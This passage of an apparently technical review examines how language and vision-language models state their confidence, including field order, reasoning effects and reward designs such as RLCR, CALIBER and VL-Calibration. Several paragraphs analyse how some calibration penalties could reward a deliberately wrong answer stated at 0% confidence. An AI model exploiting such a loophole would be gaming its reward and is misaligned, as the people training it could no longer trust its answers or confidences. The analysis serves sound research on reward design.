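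A fair comparison would also have to account for unusable responses. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions on which all eleven models gave a usable response, which reduced one set of logic problems from 230 to 86. If a format produces more unusable responses on hard questions, where models tend to be overconfident, excluding those responses makes the models look better calibrated.

All the experiments on scales described here used text-only questions. Xuan and colleagues used images but mainly varied the questions. On their problems with both an image version and a text version, GPT-4.1 was worse calibrated with images (an ECE of 0.216, compared with 0.131 for text), while o3 was better calibrated with images (0.037, compared with 0.081 for text). A scale that works well on text may therefore not work equally well on images.

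Xuan and colleagues also compared their two-round prompt with other ways of asking about images, including Top-K prompting, in which the model lists several guesses with a probability for each, and self-reflection, in which it reviews its own answer. These methods change the number of answers or the amount of reasoning as well as the response format, so they do not isolate the effect of the format.

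## Should the confidence come before the reasoning, after it, or in a separate turn?

Each token a language model writes can depend only on the input and the tokens before it, so the order of the fields determines what the stated confidence can take into account. If the confidence field comes first, the model can use only the question and the image, whereas if it comes last, the model can also use its reasoning trace and its answer. A developer can change the order by accident, for example by using software that sorts the fields of a JSON object alphabetically, which would put "answer" and "confidence" before "reasoning".

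Let $x$ be the question with its image, $r$ the reasoning trace and $a$ the answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A number written first, between the trace and the answer, or last can estimate these three probabilities:

$$P(y=1 \mid x), \qquad P(y=1 \mid x, r), \qquad P(y=1 \mid x, r, a)$$

The first is the chance that the model will solve the question, averaged over everything it might go on to write:

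$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_{r,a} P(r, a \mid x)\,P(y=1 \mid x, r, a)$$

Suppose again that seven in ten responses to the museum question end in 30,000 and three in ten end in the right answer, 26,000. If the model states its confidence first, the best number is 30% every time, because nothing yet distinguishes the right responses from the wrong ones. Confidence stated first can separate easy questions from hard ones, but only confidence stated last can also separate good attempts at a question from bad ones. If the model stated 10% after the traces that misread the June point and 80% after the others, its Brier score on this question would fall from 0.21 to 0.019.

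Asking for confidence between the reasoning and the answer is less common. *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method for training vision-language models, places both of its confidence numbers there. This is usually close to asking last, because the reasoning normally contains the answer already. The two differ when the model finishes reasoning undecided between two answers, such as 26,000 and 30,000. If asked for its confidence then, the model has to allow for either answer, while if asked last, it only has to judge the one it picked.

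### Asking for both numbers

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, gave text-only questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models, and asked for their confidence before and after answering. Confidence stated afterwards was usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC), but the gains were modest. They were largest on maths, where working through a problem reveals the most about it. On logic questions, though, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had higher AUROC for the confidence they stated before answering.

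Asking for confidence after the answer took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much compute as asking before it, because the model had to write the answer first. Someone who needs the answer anyway would use most of that compute regardless. Asking beforehand is mainly useful for deciding whether to run the model at all or send the question to a stronger one.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained text-only models to give both numbers in one response. The response has four tagged fields: a pre-confidence, the reasoning trace, the answer and a post-confidence. During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each question. The target for the pre-confidence is the share $s$ of those attempts that are right, and the target for the post-confidence is 1 or 0, depending on whether that particular attempt is right. The full reward for a well-formatted attempt is

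$$R = y + F + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{pre}}-s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{post}}-y)^2\bigr]$$

The format reward $F$ is 1 if all the tags are present, the program can extract the answer, and both confidences are valid numbers between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the attempt earns no reward at all. Suppose 30% of the attempts at a question are right, and one wrong attempt has a confidence of 60% before the reasoning and 90% after it. It earns 0 + 1 + 0.91 + 0.19 = 2.10. Lowering the second confidence to 10% would have raised this to 2.90.

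Training on all four reward terms from the start failed because the pre-confidences collapsed to a handful of values. The training method compares attempts at the same question, and all of those attempts share one pre-confidence target, so that part of the reward hardly varied and the other parts outweighed it. The researchers therefore first trained the pre-confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

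On 1,000 maths problems, the post-confidence had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger one. Among the versions trained to give a single number, the lowest ECEs were 0.059 and 0.023. But the 0.023 came from a version that writes its number first and gave almost the same confidence to every question, like the model in the first section that always states 65%. Its AUROC was only 0.508, compared with 0.797 for the larger CALIBER model. The researchers used these maths problems to choose which checkpoint to report, so their three other datasets are a fairer test. CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of six comparisons on those datasets.

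All of these scores are for the post-confidence. Finlay and colleagues report the pre-confidence only as averages, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The overall averages below combine these with the accuracies. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong.

| Questions | 7B: accuracy | 7B: before | 7B: after | 30B: accuracy | 30B: before | 30B: after |
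|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 93% | 83% |
| GPQA | 38% | 52% | 43% | 58% | 89% | 59% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 71% | 57% | 89% | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 35% | 5% | 88% | 45% |

The larger model's pre-confidence is around 90% on everything, including the questions it almost never gets right. On maths, it averaged 94% when the answer was right and 91% when it was wrong, whereas the post-confidence averaged 87% and 65%. So almost all the useful information in this model is in the post-confidence. The smaller model's pre-confidence does follow the difficulty of the questions, perhaps because it was trained on pre-confidence alone for four times as many steps.

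Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, which made the post-confidence worse calibrated on all three non-maths datasets for both models. On GPQA, the larger model's ECE was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with matched ones. Swapping probably hurt calibration because a post-confidence trained on the question's overall success rate gets the same target whether the attempt went well or badly.

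The opposite mismatch should matter less. A confidence number written before the reasoning can't depend on how the attempt turns out, so under a squared penalty its best value is the success rate, whether the target is the outcome of one attempt or the average over 32. Averaging mostly makes the target less noisy.

### Does more reasoning improve the number?

A confidence number written after the reasoning is only better if the reasoning trace contains some evidence about whether the answer is right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested this on text-only questions. They prompted each model to solve the question, reason about how confident it should be, and then pick one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). They compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same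 four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and from the maths and non-maths parts of two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

The researchers report that the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Their tables support a slightly lower count. One combination counted as a success has a worse ECE, and two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical figures on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. Correcting the miscounted combination and leaving out one of the two models with identical figures gives 26 of 30.

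Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Michael and colleagues found a similar difference. The average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for their five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

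But the reasoning models' advantage in ECE depends partly on the ten classes. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain decimal, the ECE of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, almost as high as its counterpart's 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher ECE than their counterparts. The reasoning models still had a better AUROC in every pair.

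To find out which parts of the trace matter, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked it for an answer and a confidence again.

| Change to the trace | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
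| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Reasoning about confidence made little difference, so a separate field for it, like the one in the earlier JSON example, may not add much. Removing the alternatives the model had considered and rejected worsened ECE the most. It also made the traces much shorter, so their length could explain some of the effect. Without hedges, the model became overconfident but ranked its answers better. On TriviaQA, it then gave almost every answer a confidence of 95% or 65%, and most of the answers at 95% were right.

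These results may not carry over to images, since *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that vision-language models' stated confidence changes little when the reasoning trace changes.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reached a less favourable conclusion, also on text-only questions. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. For a model that is overconfident at every level, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so confidence must have risen by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and ECE went up.

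They then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE is just the average confidence. The increase therefore shows that o3-mini became more confident in its wrong answers. It doesn't show that reasoning made o3-mini worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because its confidence in right answers may have risen by the same amount.

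Two other text-only studies that often come up on this side of the argument add little to it. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger reasoning budget. However, the model's task was to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to a statement, not to judge its own answers.

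Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) gave a small Llama model 47 trick questions in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. They argue that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but the model's ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget. These results can't both be true of the same responses, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

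By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with several correct solutions. Welch and colleagues also found that, with images, longer traces went with lower confidence, even after they controlled for whether the answer was right. This is probably because harder questions produce longer traces and lower confidence, so the result doesn't show how reasoning for longer on the same question would affect a model's confidence.

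The "yes" probability that Welch and colleagues use in place of a written confidence gave mixed results. On all four image datasets, it ranked answers worse for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B than for the ordinary version. On MathVista, the rejection ratio was 0.291 for the reasoning version and 0.473 for the ordinary one. But when they prompted the ordinary version to reason step by step, its ratio rose to 0.557.

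Most of these results fit the idea that reasoning tends to raise confidence, and that calibration improves when accuracy rises by at least as much. The main exception is Yoon and colleagues' factual questions, where calibration improved with little or no gain in accuracy. This may be because they compared ordinary traces with full reasoning traces, while Mei and colleagues compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. The first round of doubts and alternatives may help more than later ones. Yoon and colleagues found some support for this, since making models continue a finished trace by adding "Wait" to the end did not reliably improve calibration.

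### Asking in a second turn

Another option is to ask for the model's confidence in a separate prompt after it has answered, so that the request can't change the answer. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this with two small text-only models in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. After the model had written its reasoning trace and answer, a follow-up prompt asked how confident it was in that answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

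The researchers sampled ten answers to each maths question in the training set and used the share that were right as the target confidence. They trained the models only on the confidence field. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. Training collapsed when they left out the explicit question and had the model write the number in a second answer field.

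The training covered only the confidence, but it also changed the answers. Average response length rose from 227 to 289 tokens, accuracy from 68.7% to 71.3%, and the share of responses in which the model checked its own work from under 1.5% to 20%. The same weights produce the reasoning and the confidence, so training one can alter the other. Confidence training can therefore affect future answers even when the confidence is requested in a second turn, where the request itself can't affect the answer already given.

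Jang and colleagues also compared confidence given before and after the reasoning, and found similar calibration curves. They take this as a sign that the model relies more on an internal sense of uncertainty than on the visible trace. A simpler explanation is that the training target was the success rate for the whole question, which was the same for right and wrong attempts, so the model had little reason to learn to judge the particular trace.

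In another test, they moved the request for confidence before the reasoning, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. This is weak evidence about field order because the template printed for that condition still puts the confidence field last.

The disadvantage of a second turn is that the model has to judge finished text. Yoon and colleagues tried a two-turn version with their four ordinary models, and AUROC fell for three of them on both factual datasets. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, AUROC fell from 0.675 to 0.631 and ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.150. The answers changed a little between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turn.

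What the second prompt contains matters too. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), it shows the model only the question and its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adds the answer options and tells the model not to reason. Without the trace, the model is estimating a fourth probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid x, a)$$

For the museum question, the model would receive "30,000" but not the remark that the June point lies about halfway between two gridlines. It could detect this only by reading the chart again, which requires the second prompt to include the image.

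Mei and colleagues did pass on the trace, giving it to a fresh copy of the model, which had to state a confidence in the original answer without proposing a new one. A neutral request slightly raised the average ECE. Asking the copy to look for flaws lowered it, with clear improvements for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The researchers did not report AUROC, so the improvements may not mean the models found real mistakes. A prompt that makes an overconfident model less confident in every answer would also lower its ECE.

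A fixed answer is also useful for testing prompt wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) collected answers from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked about the same answers again with two paraphrases of the prompt. Any systematic change in confidence must come from the prompt, because the answers are identical.

### When the reasoning is hidden

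Many closed reasoning models write a trace that the user can see only in part or not at all, which makes the position of the confidence field misleading. If there is hidden reasoning before the response, a confidence in the first visible field comes after that reasoning. It may look like an estimate of $P(y=1 \mid x)$, but the model could already have solved the problem. Telling it not to solve the problem first doesn't fix this, since nobody outside the company can check whether it followed the instruction.

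Asking for confidence in a second turn has a similar problem. The provider's software may keep or drop the hidden trace, so the model may or may not see its earlier reasoning when it judges its answer. Researchers can't supply the trace themselves if the provider doesn't release it. Mei and colleagues left Gemini out of their review experiment because they could not get suitable access to its traces.

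A researcher using an open model can record exactly what text came before the confidence score. With a closed model, two identical response schemas can produce scores that depend on different information, and the researcher can't tell this from the responses.

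## Should a model give separate confidences for what it sees and how it reasons?

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from faulty deduction, and a user can't tell from a single confidence number which of the two is in doubt. If the museum response came with 60% for the June reading and 99% for the subtraction, instead of a single 59%, the user would know to zoom in on the June point rather than recheck the arithmetic.

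*VL-Calibration* adds that vision-language models often rely on what is typical in text instead of on the image. A model may then give a high overall confidence because its argument is fluent, even if it perceived the image poorly.

Two numbers have a clear meaning if each is a probability. Let $V$ be the event that the model reads everything relevant in the image correctly. The chance of a right answer is then

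$$P(y=1) = P(V)\,P(y=1 \mid V) + P(\text{not } V)\,P(y=1 \mid \text{not } V)$$

Visual confidence could estimate $P(V)$, the chance that the model reads the image correctly, and reasoning confidence could estimate $P(y=1 \mid V)$, the chance that its answer is right given a correct reading. If a misreading always led to a wrong answer, the overall chance of a right answer would be their product, for example 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59. But the chance of a right answer after a misreading is rarely exactly zero, because a model can misread a chart and still pick the right option by luck. None of the methods below combines its two numbers this way.

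### Asking about the image first

The simplest approach needs no training. In Xuan and colleagues' visual confidence-aware prompting, the model first describes the image and states its confidence in that description. It then receives the question and, with its first response still in context, gives an answer and a second confidence. No formula combines the two confidences, and the ECE is calculated only from the second.

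They compared this with three other prompts on the image versions of problems in mathematics, games, science and algorithms, using two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Prompt | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 72B: accuracy | 72B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Top-K (several guesses) | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
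| Image first | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

Asking about the image first gave the lowest overall ECE for both models. Self-reflection, which also takes two rounds, did better on games for both models and on algorithms for the smaller one.

Much of the advantage of describing the image first over self-reflection comes from higher accuracy. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, the 72B model's average confidence was 96.8% with a single round, 92.5% with self-reflection and 93.5% when it described the image first. The 7B model's averages were 94.4%, 91.3% and 91.6%. Both two-round prompts therefore lowered confidence by about the same amount, but describing the image first also produced more correct answers.

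An average confidence above 90% is still far too high for models that get about half the problems right. The comparison also lacks AUROC, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones. Asking for the description without a confidence would be a useful control, because the benefit may come from looking at the image more carefully rather than from rating the description.

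### How RLCR rewards a single number

*VL-Calibration* builds on RLCR, the training method that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments on scales. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) developed RLCR for text-only models in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward $z$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess earns the same reward whatever confidence the model states. RLCR subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and $z$, which makes the reward $R = z - (c - z)^2$.

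If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the first term averages $p$. The squared error averages $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as with the Brier score, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is greatest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If 30,000 had a 60% chance of being right and 26,000 had a 30% chance, the best expected rewards would be 0.36 and 0.09.

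The correctness term is needed because, with the penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0, the best possible result, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average.

A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, can favor an answer the model knows is wrong, even when the correctness term is present. An honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below about 65%. A knowingly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem. It never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

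RLCR was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using training questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing some of the necessary paragraphs. A model trained only on correctness reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same ECE and AUROC it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. The RLCR model had almost the same accuracy (62.1%), but an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. The improvement carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness.

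The RLCR schema includes a field in which the model analyses its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Adding this field to the prompt of the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the field, so the RLCR reward mattered much more than the schema.

### How VL-Calibration trains two numbers

*VL-Calibration* extends RLCR to images and splits the confidence in two. Its prompt asks the model to describe what it sees, reason, answer, analyse its confidence and then state two integers from 0 to 10. With labels in place of the tags, the museum response might look like this:

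```
Vision: March is on the 40,000 line. June is about halfway
between 60,000 and 80,000.
Reasoning: 70,000 minus 40,000 is 30,000.
Answer: 30,000
Analysis: The June point is hard to read, but the subtraction is simple.
Visual confidence: 3
Reasoning confidence: 9
```

The paper's prompt puts both numbers after the answer, but its formula for the response puts them before it.

#### Combining the numbers

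The method divides both numbers by ten and combines them with the harmonic mean. If $c_v$ is the visual confidence and $c_r$ the reasoning confidence, the combined confidence is

$$c = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

The harmonic mean of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45. It is closer to the lower number than the arithmetic mean, 0.6, so high confidence in the reasoning can't fully make up for low confidence in what the model sees. The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with three other ways of combining the two confidences.

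| Combination | Result for 0.3 and 0.9 | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 72.5% | 0.741 | 0.145 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 72.4% | 0.752 | 0.107 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 71.8% | 0.749 | 0.121 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

The arithmetic mean had the highest ECE, perhaps because it limits how low the combined confidence can go. If the visual confidence is 0.8, the combined confidence is at least 0.4, even when the reasoning confidence is 0. The harmonic mean's lead over the geometric mean is too small to show which is better. Their AUROCs differ by 0.011, and the AUROC of the harmonic-mean model had a standard deviation of 0.009 over five runs with different random seeds.

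#### Estimating visual certainty

The training data has no labels showing whether the model read each image correctly, so the researchers use an estimate of how certain the model is about its description as the training target for visual confidence. They base this estimate on two measurements.

They first test whether the description depends on the image. They hide a random 80% of the image and compute the probabilities of the next token at each point in the same description. If the model was using the image, these probabilities should change. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

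$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_w P_t(w)\,\log\frac{P_t(w)}{P'_t(w)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the description, and $P_t(w)$ and $P'_t(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ at position $t$ with the full and masked images.

The other measurement is the average entropy of the probabilities with the full image, which is low when the model strongly favours one token at each position:

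$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_w P_t(w)\,\log P_t(w)$$

The visual certainty score is $S = \log D - \log H$, with a tiny constant added to $D$ and $H$ to avoid the logarithm of zero. The score is high when the description depends heavily on the image and the model is sure of each token.

Suppose the June value is the only uncertain token in a description, and with the image masked the model gives 70,000 and 66,000 a probability of 50% each. If the full image raises the probability of 70,000 to 80%, then $D$ is 0.19, $H$ is 0.50 and the score is about −1. If it raises the probability to 98%, $D$ is 0.60, $H$ is 0.10 and the score is about 1.8.

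The example also shows a weakness in the score. The June figure is really 66,000, and a model that looks at the image but confidently misreads it still gets a high score. When the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions, the score separated right descriptions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which makes it informative but far from a substitute for labels.

The last step turns the score into a target between 0 and 1:

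$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the current training batch. A description with an average score gets a target of 0.5, and one that scores a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. They would get these targets even if the model had read every image in the batch correctly. The target ranks descriptions against each other and doesn't estimate the chance that a description is right, so a visual confidence of 0.7 trained this way shouldn't be read as a 70% chance that the model saw the image correctly.

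#### The full reward

With the paper's weights, the reward is

$$R = z - 2\,(c - z)^2 - 0.4\,(c_v - s)^2$$

The visual confidence has its own target, but the reasoning confidence affects the reward only through the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the visual target is 0.3, the deduction would be sound 90% of the time given a correct reading, and the answer has a 27% chance of being right. If the model states a visual confidence of 0.3, it maximizes its reward by stating a reasoning confidence of about 0.25, which brings the harmonic mean to 0.27. Stating 0.9 would be more informative about the deduction but would lower the reward.

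The visual confidence also depends on how likely the answer is to be right. If the visual target is 0.3 but the answer has a 70% chance of being right, a visual confidence of 0.3 can't produce a combined confidence above 0.46. The best compromise on the 0–10 scale is 5 for vision and 10 for reasoning.

Doubling the calibration penalty also removes RLCR's guarantee that the most likely answer gets the highest average reward. When the combined confidence equals $p$, the first two terms average $p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a reasoning confidence of 0 would do better, because those two terms would total 0. Accuracy rose during training, so the models don't seem to have exploited this. A penalty weight no larger than the weight on correctness would remove the incentive.

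When a response is poorly rewarded in training, the method also discourages low-certainty tokens in the visual description up to 10% more strongly and high-certainty tokens there up to 10% less strongly.

### Does splitting the number help?

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual problems and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. The paper's text gives the larger model's starting ECE as 0.204, but the thirteen results in its table average 0.401.

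The improvement was uneven. On MMMU-Pro, the smaller model's ECE was 0.335, almost the same as the 0.340 that RLCR reached with a single number. The researchers also added the parts of the method to RLCR one at a time:

| Version of the 4B model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one number | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two numbers, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two numbers, entropy target | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
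| Two numbers, masking target | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Two numbers, both signals | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both signals and token adjustment | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Splitting the confidence score into visual and reasoning parts without supervising the visual part barely changed the results. ECE went from 0.167 to 0.164, and AUROC fell slightly. This may be because the formula gives the same combined score for a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 as it does for the reverse. A reward based only on the combined score therefore can't train the model to lower the right one.

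The visual target accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Entropy alone gave about the same ECE as both signals together, but the combination had better AUROC and accuracy. Training on either signal alone was also unstable.

The table doesn't show that two confidences are necessary, because no version uses the visual certainty score to train a model that gives only one. Such a model could learn to lower its confidence when the score is low. If it did as well as the model that gives two, the benefit would come from the score and not from the second confidence.

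There is some evidence that the trained model's visual confidence helps identify visual errors. The researchers labelled responses to 1,000 problems by hand as visually correct or incorrect. The original model gave high visual confidence to both groups, while the trained model gave clearly lower confidence to the incorrect group. The researchers don't report a matching test for reasoning confidence.

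They also argue that the two numbers measure different things, since the numbers often differ. Among responses with a visual confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, the reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. But this could happen just because the reasoning confidence compensates for the gap between the visual confidence and the chance of a right answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* raises a further doubt, since it found that the trained model's numbers depend little on its reasoning trace.

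A single trained confidence gives most of the benefit to someone who only needs the chance that an answer is right, since training one with RLCR accounts for about four fifths of the total fall in ECE. Separate confidences make more sense when someone can act on the difference, for example by requesting a sharper scan when only the visual confidence is low. The visual confidence still needs its own training signal and a check against how often the model reads images correctly.

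### Does confidence fall when the image is missing or degraded?

Removing the image is a simple test of whether a model's confidence depends on it. *VL-Calibration* ran this test on DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems, and kept the text of each question.

| Model | Average confidence with image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
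| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

The original model stated about 70% confidence in answers to questions about images it had never received. VL-Calibration lowered this to 22%, which is far more sensible, but the ideal number depends on how often the model could guess correctly from the text, and the researchers don't report that. A missing image is also easier to notice than a blurred digit, so a model that does well here may still miss subtler problems.

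When an image is degraded, confidence should fall about as much as accuracy does. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested this on three older models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, by adding noise, blur or compression to images at five strengths. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. On harder questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. The question sets were small, with 36 easy and 29 hard questions.

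*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen2-VL-2B had to identify the food in each of 100 photographs from four options. Severely darkening the photographs cut its accuracy from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points, to 87%. The worked examples in the prompt may have encouraged the model to repeat the same number.

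Ferdous argues that token probabilities are a much better warning sign than stated confidence. On the original photographs, their AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence, but the model was 99% accurate, so this comparison depends on a single wrong answer. On the severely darkened photographs, where the model made 78 mistakes, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 and stated confidence had one of 0.68. The average token probability fell by only 5.7 points, so neither signal gave much warning.

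Du, Wang and colleagues also found that confidence responded weakly to image damage (*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, CVPR 2026). They calculated confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model for a number, so their results don't directly concern stated confidence. On visual maths problems, adding noise lowered the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.32, on a scale where the paper's example responses score between about 15 and 17. Turning parts of the image into a mosaic raised it by 0.11.

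They then trained the model to be more confident on original images than on noisy ones, and to be confident when right and unconfident when wrong. After this training, confidence fell by 1.39 with noise and by 0.86 with a mosaic, but ECE on the original images fell only from 0.646 to 0.622. A model can therefore become more sensitive to image quality and still be badly calibrated.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, trained stated confidence in a similar way. One part of their method rewards higher confidence in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. The other compares a clean image with a corrupted copy and applies the penalty

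$$\max\bigl(0,\; c_{\text{corrupted}} - c_{\text{clean}} + m + \alpha s\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the corruption, and $m$ and $\alpha$ set how large the drop in confidence must be. The penalty is zero only if confidence on the corrupted image is at least $m + \alpha s$ lower than on the original. The same drop is required even when the corruption doesn't affect the answer, such as noise in an empty corner of a chart.

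The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are below. "Severe" is the average over the three strongest corruption levels. The last two columns again show average confidence, estimated by adding accuracy and ECE.

| Training | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: severe | ECE: clean | ECE: severe | Estimated confidence: clean | Estimated confidence: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 | 95.3% | 95.8% |
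| Ranking-aware | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 | 91.3% | 91.8% |

These figures don't support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the clean–corrupted comparison teaches the model to lower its confidence as the image gets worse. ECE improved at least as much on clean images as on corrupted ones, and the estimated confidence didn't fall with corruption. The training seems to have made the model less confident overall, which helps any overconfident model. The paper doesn't report average confidence at each severity, which would test this directly. The corruption also reduced accuracy by less than two points, so even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence would have changed little.

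In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a more targeted approach, using other models to locate the object in question and adding noise only to it. They trained the model to express less confidence as the noise increased, from 100% with no noise to 0% with the maximum. They also asked about "the model's answer" instead of "your answer", because they found that asking about "your answer" led to inflated confidence.

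Setting the confidence target by noise level ties confidence to the relevant part of the image, but the scale is arbitrary. A model might recognise a steak 95% of the time at the noise level labelled 50%, and training would then make it underconfident. At the maximum noise level, the label is 0%, but a yes-or-no guess could be right half the time. Using the model's measured accuracy at each noise level as the target would avoid both problems.

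## How is the number extracted, and what happens when it is missing?

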